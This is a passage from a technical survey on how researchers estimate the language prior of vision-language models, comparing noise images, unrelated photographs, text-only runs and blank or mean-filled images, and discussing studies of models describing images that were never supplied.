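If images are weighted by how likely they are to accompany the words "A kitchen with a", pictures of kitchens get nearly all the weight. If an experimenter averages over random photographs instead, the model has to continue a sentence about a kitchen while it receives pictures of beaches and streets.

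### Noise images and web photographs

Lin and colleagues estimated the image average for whole captions, because they wanted to stop models from preferring common captions to correct ones. In one of their examples, people are posing in a kitchen, but "people are cooking in a kitchen" is the more common kind of caption. They score a caption *t* for an image *i* by

$$\text{score}(t, i) = \frac{P(t \mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}$$

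where *α* ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). To estimate *P*(*t*), they averaged BLIP's score for the caption over a sample of images, either Gaussian noise or photographs from LAION, the web collection that BLIP had learned from. They compared the samples on Winoground, which has pairs of pictures whose captions contain the same words in a different order. A model gets credit if it chooses the right caption for both pictures. BLIP did so for 27.0% of the pairs without correction.

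| Images in the sample | Correct with noise images | Correct with web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.0% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 36.3% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 36.4% | 34.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.3% | 35.2% |

Three noise images did only 0.8 points better than 1,000 photographs, a difference of about three of Winoground's 400 pairs. The researchers also chose the best *α* for each sample on the test data itself.

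The results with photographs were still improving at a sample size of 1,000. The average converges slowly if few photographs match the caption. Suppose one photograph in a thousand gives a caption a probability of 0.001 and the others give it practically zero. The true average is one in a million, but a sample of ten photographs will usually contain no match, so the estimate will be practically zero.

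Real photographs did better than noise images on COCO and Flickr30k, where the model had to find a picture's caption among thousands. When Lin and colleagues averaged over the test set's own images, the model's first choice was correct for 48.0% of pictures on COCO and 63.6% on Flickr30k, compared with 40.4% and 48.5% when they used three noise images. At full correction, the noise images reduced accuracy on Flickr30k from 34.6% to 27.8%.

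None of these scores shows which sample gives the better estimate of the average. A benchmark checks only how the captions rank, and very different estimates can produce the same ranking. If one estimate is the square of another, halving *α* for the squared estimate makes the corrected scores identical. Multiplying every estimate by a thousand also leaves the ranking unchanged.

Averaging over the test images also helps match captions to pictures, because the correction then compares how well a caption fits this picture with how well it fits the other candidates. This advantage has little to do with estimating a prior, since the comparison is useful whether or not the average resembles the one over BLIP's training images.

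The correction may also work because the estimate contains an error. Lin and colleagues suspect that BLIP scores common captions too high, so that its score is the true probability multiplied by $P(t)^\beta$ for some unknown *β*. Averaging that score over images gives $P(t)^{1+\beta}$, which contains the same error. Dividing by this average therefore cancels the error, while dividing by the caption's true frequency would not. As evidence for the error, they report that the correction helped even on samples of BLIP's training data. But it should help there even without the error, because each caption in such a test belongs to one picture, so being common doesn't make a caption more likely to be the right one.

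A direct test would compare the noise estimate for each caption with an average over a very large set of photographs.

### One black image

Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, considered averaging over *N* random photographs but used a single black image instead. The average takes *N* extra runs for every pair of image and text, and its accuracy is hard to guarantee. Their formula for it also uses the mean of the log-probabilities, which differs from the logarithm of the mean probability. For the kitchen and the beach, the mean probability of "yes" is 0.47, but averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives √(0.90 × 0.04) = 0.19.

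Their score for a text of *l* tokens is

$$\text{MASS} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t} \ln \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, v)}{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, v_{\text{black}})}$$

One test of MASS used 723 grey photographs of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables. For a grey tomato, the model had to give "The tomato is gray" a higher score than "The tomato is red". The wrong caption had the higher average score for a third of the kinds with the ordinary likelihood, but for only one kind with MASS.

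The test shows that the black-image run captures some of the model's expectation about colour, but it is a weak check on the estimate. A grey tomato passes if the model favours "gray" over "red" more for the tomato than for the black image. A baseline that greatly exaggerated the expectation of red would pass even more easily. Because the test used only the grey photographs, it could not reveal a correction so strong that the model would call a red tomato grey.

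Some of the improvement attributed to MASS must have another cause. On Winoground, LLaVA chose the right picture for both captions 24.7% of the time with the ordinary likelihood and 31.8% with MASS. The black image cannot explain this gain, because its term depends only on the caption and cancels out when two pictures are compared for the same caption. The paper's formula for the ordinary score averages probabilities, while MASS averages log-probabilities. That difference is the more likely cause, and it may have affected the tomato test too.

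### Unrelated photographs

Replacing the image with a real photograph from elsewhere in the dataset gives a VLM the kind of input it normally receives, which avoids the risk that it responds strangely to a black rectangle or to noise. This method is older than today's VLMs. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) estimates the contribution of a text by running the model on that text with every image in the dataset. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) gives each question the image of another randomly chosen test question and averages the accuracy over five such swaps.

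These swaps give every photograph the same weight, whatever the question. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that this makes image and text independent, whereas in the original dataset a question about a clock usually came with a photograph of one. It adds that swapping in an image that keeps the correct answer the same and swapping in one that changes it have opposite effects, which can cancel in the average.

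Results from Gat and colleagues suggest that swapping the photograph adds misleading evidence as well as removing the right evidence. LXMERT, a 2019 model, answered 52.7% of number questions correctly with the right images and 14.6% with swapped ones. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 19.0%, and the model should have come close to that if it had fallen back on common numbers. More likely, it sometimes counted the objects in the wrong photograph. On yes/no questions, it scored 85.3% with the right images and 64.6% with swapped ones, compared with 49.5% for the most common answer, so the wording of those questions did help.

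Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, use a single unrelated photograph as the baseline for contrastive decoding. They argue that the prior comes from the language model and stays the same when the picture changes. Let *V* be the set of plausible next words that relate to the picture, and *T* the set that comes from the prior. Another photograph has its own visual words, *V*′, but the same *T*. Removing its words from the original set leaves

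$$(V \cup T) \setminus (V' \cup T) = V \quad \text{if } V' \cap V = \varnothing$$

For a kitchen without a refrigerator, *V* might contain "sink" and "cupboard", and *T* might contain "refrigerator". If the other photograph shows a beach, *V*′ might contain "sand" and "umbrella". The subtraction then removes "refrigerator" and keeps "sink" and "cupboard". To make *V* and *V*′ unlikely to overlap, the researchers choose the least similar of 40,504 COCO photographs, as measured by CLIP.

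The argument can fail in several ways. If both photographs contain a person, the subtraction penalizes "person" even though the word is correct. If the kitchen does contain a refrigerator, "refrigerator" belongs to both *V* and *T*, and the subtraction penalizes a correct claim. This is the overdetermination problem again, which the definitions exclude by treating visual words and prior words as separate. The subtraction also misses an image prior, because a photograph of a beach doesn't make the model expect a refrigerator.

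The evidence that the prior stays constant is limited. Zhao and colleagues show that LLaVA-1.5 continues the same opening words in much the same way for completely different images, but this may be because the opening words already determine most of what follows. They also divide the prior into an "essential" part, which keeps the text fluent, and a "detrimental" part, which causes hallucinations. To separate the two, they measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-word distributions for two different images and treat anything above 0.0001 as detrimental. By this criterion, hallucinations arise where the outputs differ most between images. That difference could come from the visual content, the prior or both, and comparing two images cannot show which.

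The method still reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's long captions. The table shows how many captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and how many of the image's objects the model mentioned.

| What the decoding subtracts | Captions with an absent object | Present objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.6% | 72.6% |
| Text-only run | 54.6% | 76.6% |
| Random photograph | 46.6% | 76.7% |
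| Least similar photograph | 43.8% | 75.0% |

Objects appearing in both photographs evidently did little harm here, since the model mentioned more of the objects present than before. Zhao and colleagues found no strong correlation between similarity and performance, although the least similar photograph also did better than a random one in shorter captions (18.0% against 21.6%). They think the text-only run did worse because removing the image disrupts the model's internal representations. A better result after subtraction doesn't show that the baseline estimates the prior accurately, and the same applies to the caption scores of Lin and colleagues.

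For a yes/no question such as "Is there a refrigerator?", an unrelated photograph has the same weakness as a black rectangle, since the model's answer may simply describe the substitute picture. With photographs, the correct answer also depends on which one the experimenter happens to draw. Averaging over many photographs removes that variation, but the result still depends on how many of them contain refrigerators.

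### Choosing the quantity for an object claim

The original language model's prior helps show where a VLM's association came from. If the original model already connects kitchens with refrigerators, training with images didn't create that connection. If the original model doesn't, the VLM may have learned the connection from captions or photographs.

A text-only run directly tests whether the VLM would claim that there is a refrigerator if a user forgot to attach the picture. The same run cannot show what produced that claim when a photograph was attached, because the image and the language prior could each have been enough to produce it.

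To measure how much a particular photograph contributed to a "yes", an experimenter needs the image average and must state which collection of images it covers. In the two-picture example, the kitchen photograph raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2.32 compared with an equal mix of kitchens and beaches, but by only 1.42 if three quarters of the pictures are kitchens.

To test whether the model reports a refrigerator because it recognises a kitchen, the experimenter can average its answers over photographs of kitchens without refrigerators. An average over all kinds of pictures would be too broad. If the model answers "yes" for most of these kitchens, the setting alone is probably enough to produce that answer. If it does so only for kitchens with a tall white cupboard, it is more likely to be misreading the cupboard.

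## Removing the image from the prompt

The text-only answer is harder to measure than it looks. The experimenter has to ask the question without the picture, but there are several ways to remove a picture, and each changes something besides the visual evidence.

### Four ways to remove an image

Most experimenters leave the image out of the request. The software that prepares the prompt follows a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each message and image begins and ends. Without an image, the template adds no image markers, so the model receives an ordinary text message that mentions a picture.

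An experimenter with access to the model's internals can instead run the encoder as usual and delete the visual tokens before they reach the language model. *Seeing without Looking* deleted up to three quarters of them. Deleting all of them can leave image markers with nothing between them, an input that was probably absent from the model's training data.

A third option is to fill the image slot with neutral vectors. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tried zeros, random vectors, and the vector for a space or line break repeated in every position. Finally, the experimenter can query a language model alone, either the one the VLM was built on or an unrelated one.

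| Method | Length of the input | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image left out of the request | Text only | The image markers disappear and the question moves forward |
| Visual tokens deleted | Text and any remaining markers | The question moves forward, unless the experimenter keeps the old position numbers |
| Neutral vectors in the image slot | Same as with the image | The slot contains vectors that no photograph would produce |
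| Language model queried alone | Text only | The model has different weights and often a different template |

In LLaVA-1.5 the visual tokens normally come before the question, so removing them moves the question 576 positions earlier. Each token's attention to itself and the tokens before it adds up to a fixed total, so the share that went to the image now goes to the text. As a result, a word that had little influence in the real-image run can have more in the baseline run.

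Text without images is familiar to VLMs. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), for example, tuned the models in *Learning to See Before Seeing* on about 1.5 million text-only instructions and 2 million with images. But training rarely includes questions about an image that is missing, which are what a text-only run uses. The same researchers tried adding a round of training on image questions with the images withheld. This raised one model's average benchmark score from 38.6% to 39.6%, though scores on charts and on text in images fell. They advise against making this standard practice, because a model should notice that an image is missing.

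### LLaVA and its language model

The first and last methods in the table can give different answers, because a VLM without a picture does not simply revert to its language model. Kim and colleagues tested this with MMLU and ARC, two collections of text-only multiple-choice exam questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 39.8% correctly, while Vicuna, the language model it is built on, answered 53.9% correctly. The gap was much smaller for a newer pair, at 81.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 83.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

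The researchers attribute LLaVA's poor result to the mismatch between training with images and answering without them. Training with images may instead have changed Vicuna's weights and made it worse at exams, with or without a picture. Their own results favour this explanation, since accuracy rose only to 40.1% when they gave LLaVA a picture generated to help with each question. Filling the image slot with zeros, spaces, random vectors, or black and white images made little difference or lowered accuracy.

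They did raise accuracy to 62.2% by training a small module to write suitable vectors into the slot. They conclude that the model needs meaningful substitutes for the missing image, not just any tokens. However, the module was trained on 2,000 exam questions with their answers, while the fillers had no training. The module also raised LLaVA's accuracy well above Vicuna's, so it must have done more than restore the accuracy lost without the image.

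Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the missing image itself matters. LLaVA answered 88.3% of a set of questions about photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced each photograph with a detailed description that LLaVA had written, accuracy fell to 72.3%. They then had an image generator draw a picture from each description, and accuracy rose to 84.4%, recovering three quarters of the loss. The generator had no access to the photograph, so it could add only typical details to the description. This suggests that LLaVA uses information better when it comes from a picture than from text. A text-only run may therefore lower accuracy partly because the model works less well with text alone, and a two-run comparison includes this loss in the image's measured contribution.

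LLaVA was also overconfident without images. On the exam questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 42 percentage points, compared with 20 for Vicuna. Dividing all its logits by a suitable constant reduced the gap to about 10 points. This division would also change a prior share calculated from probabilities, even though every answer stayed the same.

### Questions about images that were never supplied

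Models frequently answer as if the missing image were there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens using Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, bird species, licence plates and satellite views. They sent each question without an image and, in the main test, without further instructions. They call a reply a *mirage* if it describes the non-existent image without expressing doubt.

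All the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Adding a line that said the message had one attachment also raised the rate. GPT-5 scored the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rate may therefore include bare answers with no description.

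The invented details were specific but inconsistent. Asked to identify the celestial object in the image, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a non-existent newspaper as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another. Han and colleagues found similar disagreement when they asked models which of four things was visible in an image but supplied no image. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a person's arm, and o3 a building. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it saw no image.

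So a single text-only answer can be one draw from a wide range. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without attaching an image. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diseases were more common in total, and heart attacks and skin cancer came up often. Perhaps the model has learned that medical images in its training data, or the ones people want diagnosed, tend to show disease. If so, its answers reflect the images that usually accompany such a request, and are closer to the image average than to the health of the general population.

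### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models retained 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This percentage is not corrected for chance, but the paper includes enough detail to correct it for three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). In the table, the first number is the percentage of accuracy retained, and the number in brackets is the same percentage corrected for chance.

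| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 5 options | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.47 (0.25) |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 5 options | 0.67 (0.52) | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.49 (0.31) |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 0.63 (0.45) | 0.73 (0.57) | 0.55 (0.35) |

Even without the correction, most of these figures are below the 70–80% average. They also conflict with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The detailed counts come from a later part of the study and may belong to separate runs. The models still did far better than chance without images.

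Some of that success may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned the benchmark's patterns or seen its questions. They also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the VLMs they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Language models can evidently exploit regularities in how people write benchmark questions, and those regularities are weak evidence of what a VLM expects to find in a kitchen.

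The researchers propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On the three benchmarks in the table, this left only 23–26% of the questions. Lucky guesses account for much of that loss. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions.

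### Telling the model that the image is missing

In all these runs, nothing in the prompt indicated that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked it to take its best guess and give its reasons. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. With the announcement, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If the announcement made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

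The researchers suggest that the model constructs a plausible image when the prompt implies there is one, picking up hidden patterns in the question as it does so, but reasons more cautiously from the text when told there is none. That fits the result, but the added instruction also told the model to guess, which might make it put in less effort. A third run could separate the two effects by announcing the missing image and asking for a careful answer. The comparison also covers only one model and one wording.

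Whatever the cause, removing the same image gave two different measurements of the prior. If *m* is the message that the image is missing, the two runs estimate

$$p_\theta(y \mid \varnothing, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_\theta(y \mid \varnothing, x, m)$$

The first is the usual text-only answer, and it is the one to compare with the real-image run because the method requires the same text in both runs. For the refrigerator question, the second is closer to the model's estimate of whether the missing photograph would contain a refrigerator, so it is useful for finding out what the model rates as likely. The second can also understate how well a benchmark can be answered without images, which is a problem for benchmark designers who use guessing to filter out questions that don't need the image.

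An experimenter who uses a commercial product may not know whether they are measuring the model or safeguards added to it. Asadi and colleagues found that models reported that an image was missing more often in the companies' chat applications than through their programming interfaces. They suspect that hidden safeguards explain the difference, but when the prompt mentioned an attachment, the models again answered as if they had seen an image.

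### One failure or two?

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that mirages arise in two ways. In the first, *textual bias*, the model answers directly from the question and ignores anything visual. In the second, the *spurious image*, it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from that. For the refrigerator question, textual bias would be a habit of answering "yes" to this wording, while a spurious image would involve something like an imagined kitchen.

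Researchers looked for traces of mirages in a model's internal vectors while it processed a real image. To label the answers, they ran each question with and without the image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the real-image reply mirage-like. If the model instead replied that it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the real-image reply non-mirage. They then had another model rephrase each question four times and kept cases in which the same image and nearly the same question had produced both labels.

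A simple linear classifier was used to predict the label from the internal vectors, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, its accuracy was 75% for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, its accuracy was 57–68%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached about 60% on VQA-RAD, so the internal vectors seem to contain information beyond the wording.

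The labels are imperfect. When the answers with and without the image match, the image and the text may each have been enough to produce that answer. A refusal without the image also doesn't show that the model used the image when it was there. Another classifier, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. But the label depends on what the model said without the image, so a classifier that receives the text-only vectors already has much of the information needed to predict the label.

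The argument for two separate failures is based on differences between benchmarks. Among the questions that led to mirages, a model classified 98% in VQA-RAD as ones a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images, while those on the other two benchmarks are a mixture of the two failures, which is harder for one classifier to detect.

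They also measured how much the question alone helps, with what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $Q$ the question and $Q_\varnothing$ the empty prompt "What is the answer?". The empty prompt provides a no-question baseline, which the two-run measures lack. For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the text hurt on VQA-RAD and helped on the other two. The question format may explain part of this difference. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice, and a question with lettered options makes every letter more probable than the empty prompt does, whatever the question is about.

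Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two failures as a hypothesis and did not alter the internal vectors to see whether the answers changed. If they are right, a text-only run combines the effects of a link between words and answers with those of a link between words and imagined scenes, which a real photograph might replace. Only the first link would probably stay the same when the model receives a picture of a kitchen.

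### Refusals and empty replies

The reply "I can't see an image" doesn't show how strong a model's language prior is. The model may associate kitchens with refrigerators as strongly as one that answers "yes" when asked whether a kitchen has a refrigerator. But the reply is neither correct nor the same as the model's answer with the real image, so most scoring methods lower the share attributed to language priors and attribute the difference to the image. Poorly written software can also misread "no image was provided" as a "no".

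Suppose a model wrongly reports a refrigerator in 100 photographs of kitchens. Without the photographs, it answers "yes" 45 times and "no" 15 times, and refuses 40 times. If refusals count as disagreement, the experimenter attributes 45% of the errors to the language prior. Dropping the refusals raises that share to 45 out of 60, or 75%. If the model had been forced to answer, the share could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%.

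Recent models differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer when the image is missing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science, with and without the images. Without the images, the models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of replies. The rate was 51.2% for Grok 4.7 and 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra, but 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and zero for Claude Opus 5. The models were prompted for an answer, which probably discouraged refusals.

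The researchers counted refusals as wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% with images and 19.9% without, so it retained 19.9/53.7 = 0.37 of its accuracy. It refused 48.0% of the questions when it had no image. Excluding those refusals, its text-only accuracy is 19.9/(1 − 0.480) = 38.3%, and it retained 38.3/53.7 = 0.71 of its accuracy. The table gives the same calculation for three other models.

| Model | Accuracy with images | Text-only accuracy | Refusals over the missing image | Retained, refusals wrong | Retained, refusals dropped |
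|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

GPT-6 Astra appears to rely on the text much less than Gemini 4 Argon if refusals are counted as wrong, but more if they are dropped. Dropping them probably makes the ratio too high, because a model is more likely to answer when the text contains clues to the answer. Computing real-image accuracy only on the questions the model answered without images would be fairer, but the result would apply only to those questions.

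Refusals in the real-image run have the opposite effect. Claude Opus 5.5 gave empty replies to 500 of the questions with images, and Han, Zhang and colleagues attribute such replies from Claude models to safety filters. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy with images was 30.6% over all the questions but 55.5% over those it answered. Its text-only accuracy was 20.9%, which is 0.68 of the first figure and 0.38 of the second. The 0.38 ratio is too low if the filters also blocked some text-only questions.

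Molmo-7B-D is the extreme case, because it returned nothing without an image. Meivar and colleagues asked twelve models to estimate the sizes of objects in photographs, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. Scoring Molmo's empty replies as wrong would have put its prior at zero, and dropping them would have left nothing to score. When a grey image replaced the photographs, Molmo was right 13.9% of the time on one set, compared with 19.3% with the real photographs. On the other set, it did better with the grey image (28.1%) than with the real photographs (21.4%). Molmo clearly had a prior about object sizes that was hidden by its empty replies. The grey image doesn't work for every model either. LLaVA-v1.6 answered text-only questions, but gave a usable number for only one of 331 questions with a grey image.

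Experimenters can reduce refusals by asking for a guess, but GPT-5.1's results suggest that this changes the prior they want to measure. They can also compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first position of the answer, even if the model would have written something else. But if the model would have refused, both probabilities may be too small to rescale reliably.

Developers can also train a model to refuse. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten models this way, and they stopped giving unsupported answers about blank images. An experimenter who scored their refusals as wrong would conclude that the language prior had disappeared, even if the models still associated kitchens with refrigerators as strongly as before.

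## Blank and mean-filled images

A uniform image keeps the image markers and the question in their usual positions, and the model isn't asked about a missing image. But the model still receives an image, and the content of that image can affect its answer.

### Inside the encoder

The first layer of an encoder such as CLIP converts each patch of the picture into a vector and adds another vector that marks the patch's position. With $u_i$ for the pixel values of patch *i*, *E* for the layer's weights and $p_i$ for the position vector, the encoder starts from

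$$z_i = E u_i + p_i$$

In a uniform image, every patch embedding $u_i$ is the same, so the 576 starting vectors in LLaVA-1.5 differ only in their position embeddings $p_i$. Later layers mix these vectors, and the 576 resulting visual tokens are not identical.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) explains that Qwen3-VL divides images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and merges each block of four into one visual token. A 512 × 512 image gives 256 tokens, while a 256 × 256 blank image gives 64, so the blank image needs to be the same size as the original to give the same number of tokens.

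Uniform visual tokens seem to do little harm when the question isn't about them. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in exam questions with pictures, between four and five per question on average. As a control, they restored the words and added pure white pictures of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the text-only result, so the longer input alone had little effect. The exam questions didn't ask about the white pictures, so this result may not extend to questions about an image's content, such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?"

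### Black and average colour

Researchers sometimes describe a blank image as "zeros", which can mean two different colours. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Image Processors*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives the normalisation step as

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is a channel's value, *μ* its average and *σ* its spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, CLIP's averages for red, green and blue are 0.4815, 0.4578 and 0.4082, according to *image preprocessing*, a page on an open version of CLIP. The spreads are 0.2686, 0.2613 and 0.2758.

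A pixel set to zero before normalisation is black, and its red channel becomes (0 − 0.4815)/0.2686 = −1.79. A pixel set to zero after normalisation corresponds to *x* = *μ*, which is approximately (123, 117, 104) on the 0–255 scale, a brownish grey.

| Picture | RGB before normalisation | Red after | Green after | Blue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −1.79 | −1.75 | −1.48 |
| Mean-filled | 123, 117, 104 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
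| Mid-grey | 127, 127, 127 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 2.15 |

Writing zeros into the image file produces a black image, while setting the normalised values to zero produces a mean-filled one. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses "a black-image baseline in normalized pixel space", which could mean either. The colour of the mean-filled image also depends on the model. If preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from every channel, the image is mid-grey.

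A mean-filled image becomes all zeros once CLIP's preprocessing subtracts the mean. CLIP's first layer multiplies these values without adding a constant, so the patches contribute nothing and the encoder starts from the position vectors alone. Even so, the mean-filled image only approximates "no input". In the photographs CLIP was trained on, a patch of zeros was a patch of brownish grey, and the later layers still compute features for it.

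### Is the average colour familiar?

LLaVA's training images may have contained a lot of this colour. The *mm utils* file in its code can pad a photograph to a square with the average colour, rounded down to (122, 116, 104). After normalisation, all three channels of the padding are within about 0.01 of zero. A photograph of 640 × 480 pixels gets a band of 80 pixels above and below. Shrinking the square to 336 × 336 reduces each band to 42 pixels, or three rows of patches, so about 144 of the 576 patches are almost entirely padding.

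The user enhaoz reports in *image processing is different from the github version* that the original release of LLaVA-1.5-7B has padding switched on. If training used the same setting, which seems likely, many training images had borders of the average colour, but few, if any, consisted entirely of it.

The same user noticed that the version Hugging Face distributes crops photographs instead. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation confirms that users have to turn on padding to reproduce the original model's logits. Cropping a 640 × 480 photograph to its central square removes a quarter of it. If the refrigerator stood near the edge, the crop would remove it from the real-image run too, and a "no" would look like a misreading.

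The padding colour is more familiar to some models than to others. LLaVA-1.5-HD, a variant for larger pictures, discards visual tokens that come only from padding, according to the supplement to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu et al., 2024). Its encoder processes the colour, but its language model doesn't receive those tokens. Pixtral's software pads with black by default, according to a forum post, *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*. A familiar colour might lead the language model to disregard the visual tokens, or a whole frame of padding might be as unfamiliar as any other blank picture. None of these sources tests which is true.

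### Average pixels and average tokens

A mean-filled picture is different from an image slot filled with an average visual token. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) gives some models a "null image" and states that the result is an average representation of all the images seen in training. That would require the encoder to be linear. With *f* for the encoder and projector together and $\bar v$ for the mean-filled picture, the two quantities are

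$$f(\bar v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(v_j)$$

A model's output on the average image can differ from the average of its outputs on each image. For example, if *f* squares its input and the only two images are −1 and 1, the average image is 0 and *f* gives 0, but the average of the two outputs is 1.

The mean-filled picture has the same colour everywhere, so it also differs from a pixel-by-pixel average of photographs, which would preserve common layouts such as a light sky above darker ground. The average token that Neo and colleagues computed from 50,000 images reflects what photographs have in common, but it may not resemble any token that a real photograph produces. Neither the mean-filled picture nor the average token gives the image average, which is an average of the model's answers.

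*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* takes the most common answer across four baselines: a black image, a white image, a noise image, and either the null image or a language model alone. On the refrigerator question, the black, white and noise images contain no refrigerator, so three correct "no" answers could outvote a "yes" that came from the question's wording.

### Evidence in a blank picture

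Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, subtract a blank image's scores during decoding. A blank image is still visual input, although they argue that it provides none and so reduces the VLM to a language-only model. In the invented kitchen example, the log-odds of "yes" were 1.25 lower with a black image than in the text-only run, and some or all of that drop could be the model correctly responding to a picture with no refrigerator. The text-only run has its own faults, so the difference between the two runs doesn't measure this effect exactly.

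Their experiment does show that words still influence the model when the image is blank. When they changed the opening of the prompt from "In this picture" to "On the road", the score for "car" rose substantially. Both runs used the same blank image, so the difference should come mostly from the words. This was only one example, but an experimenter could test kitchens the same way, by asking about a refrigerator "in this kitchen" and "in this picture" with the same black image and comparing the two answers.

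When a question is about colour, a model can also answer with the colour of the blank image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* includes a picture of a pink raven for which the model gave most of its probability to "black". If an experimenter tested for that prior with a black image, the answer "black" could come from the prior or from the image. A white image would separate the two. The black baseline in *MASS* might likewise have affected the scores for the grey tomato.

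A model may also treat a black image as a night photograph, a covered lens or a failed upload. A dark kitchen could still contain a refrigerator, so a model that treats the image as a night scene might be less likely to answer "no" when asked about one. A model that treats it as a failed upload might decline to answer.

| Possible effect of a blank picture | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model notices that the picture is blank and mentions it | Measured in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* |
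| The model answers "no" because it sees no object | The answer is correct for the blank picture, but a single run can't show whether this is why the model gave it |
| The uniform colour influences an answer about colour | Plausible |
| Black suggests night or a failed upload | Plausible |
| The average colour looks like padding | Plausible |

### Teaching models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* measured how often models detect that an image is unsuitable, and trained them to do so more often. The researchers paired each question with four images: the correct one, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. For example, a question about a chest X-ray might come with another patient's X-ray or a scanned document. The ten domains were mostly medical images, documents and academic subjects, and the final test had 1,000 questions.

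GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions of the images. It counted a reply to a black or wrong image as a mirage unless the reply acknowledged the problem or, for a wrong image, described what the image showed. A reply that described the missing subject as if it were present always counted as a mirage.

Training had two stages. The first adjusted the projector so that a question's representation matched the correct image better than wrong ones. The second used 3,000 questions with all four kinds of image and taught the language model to answer when given the correct image and decline when given any other. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies that counted as mirages. The results after training are averages over four runs.

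| Image supplied with the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
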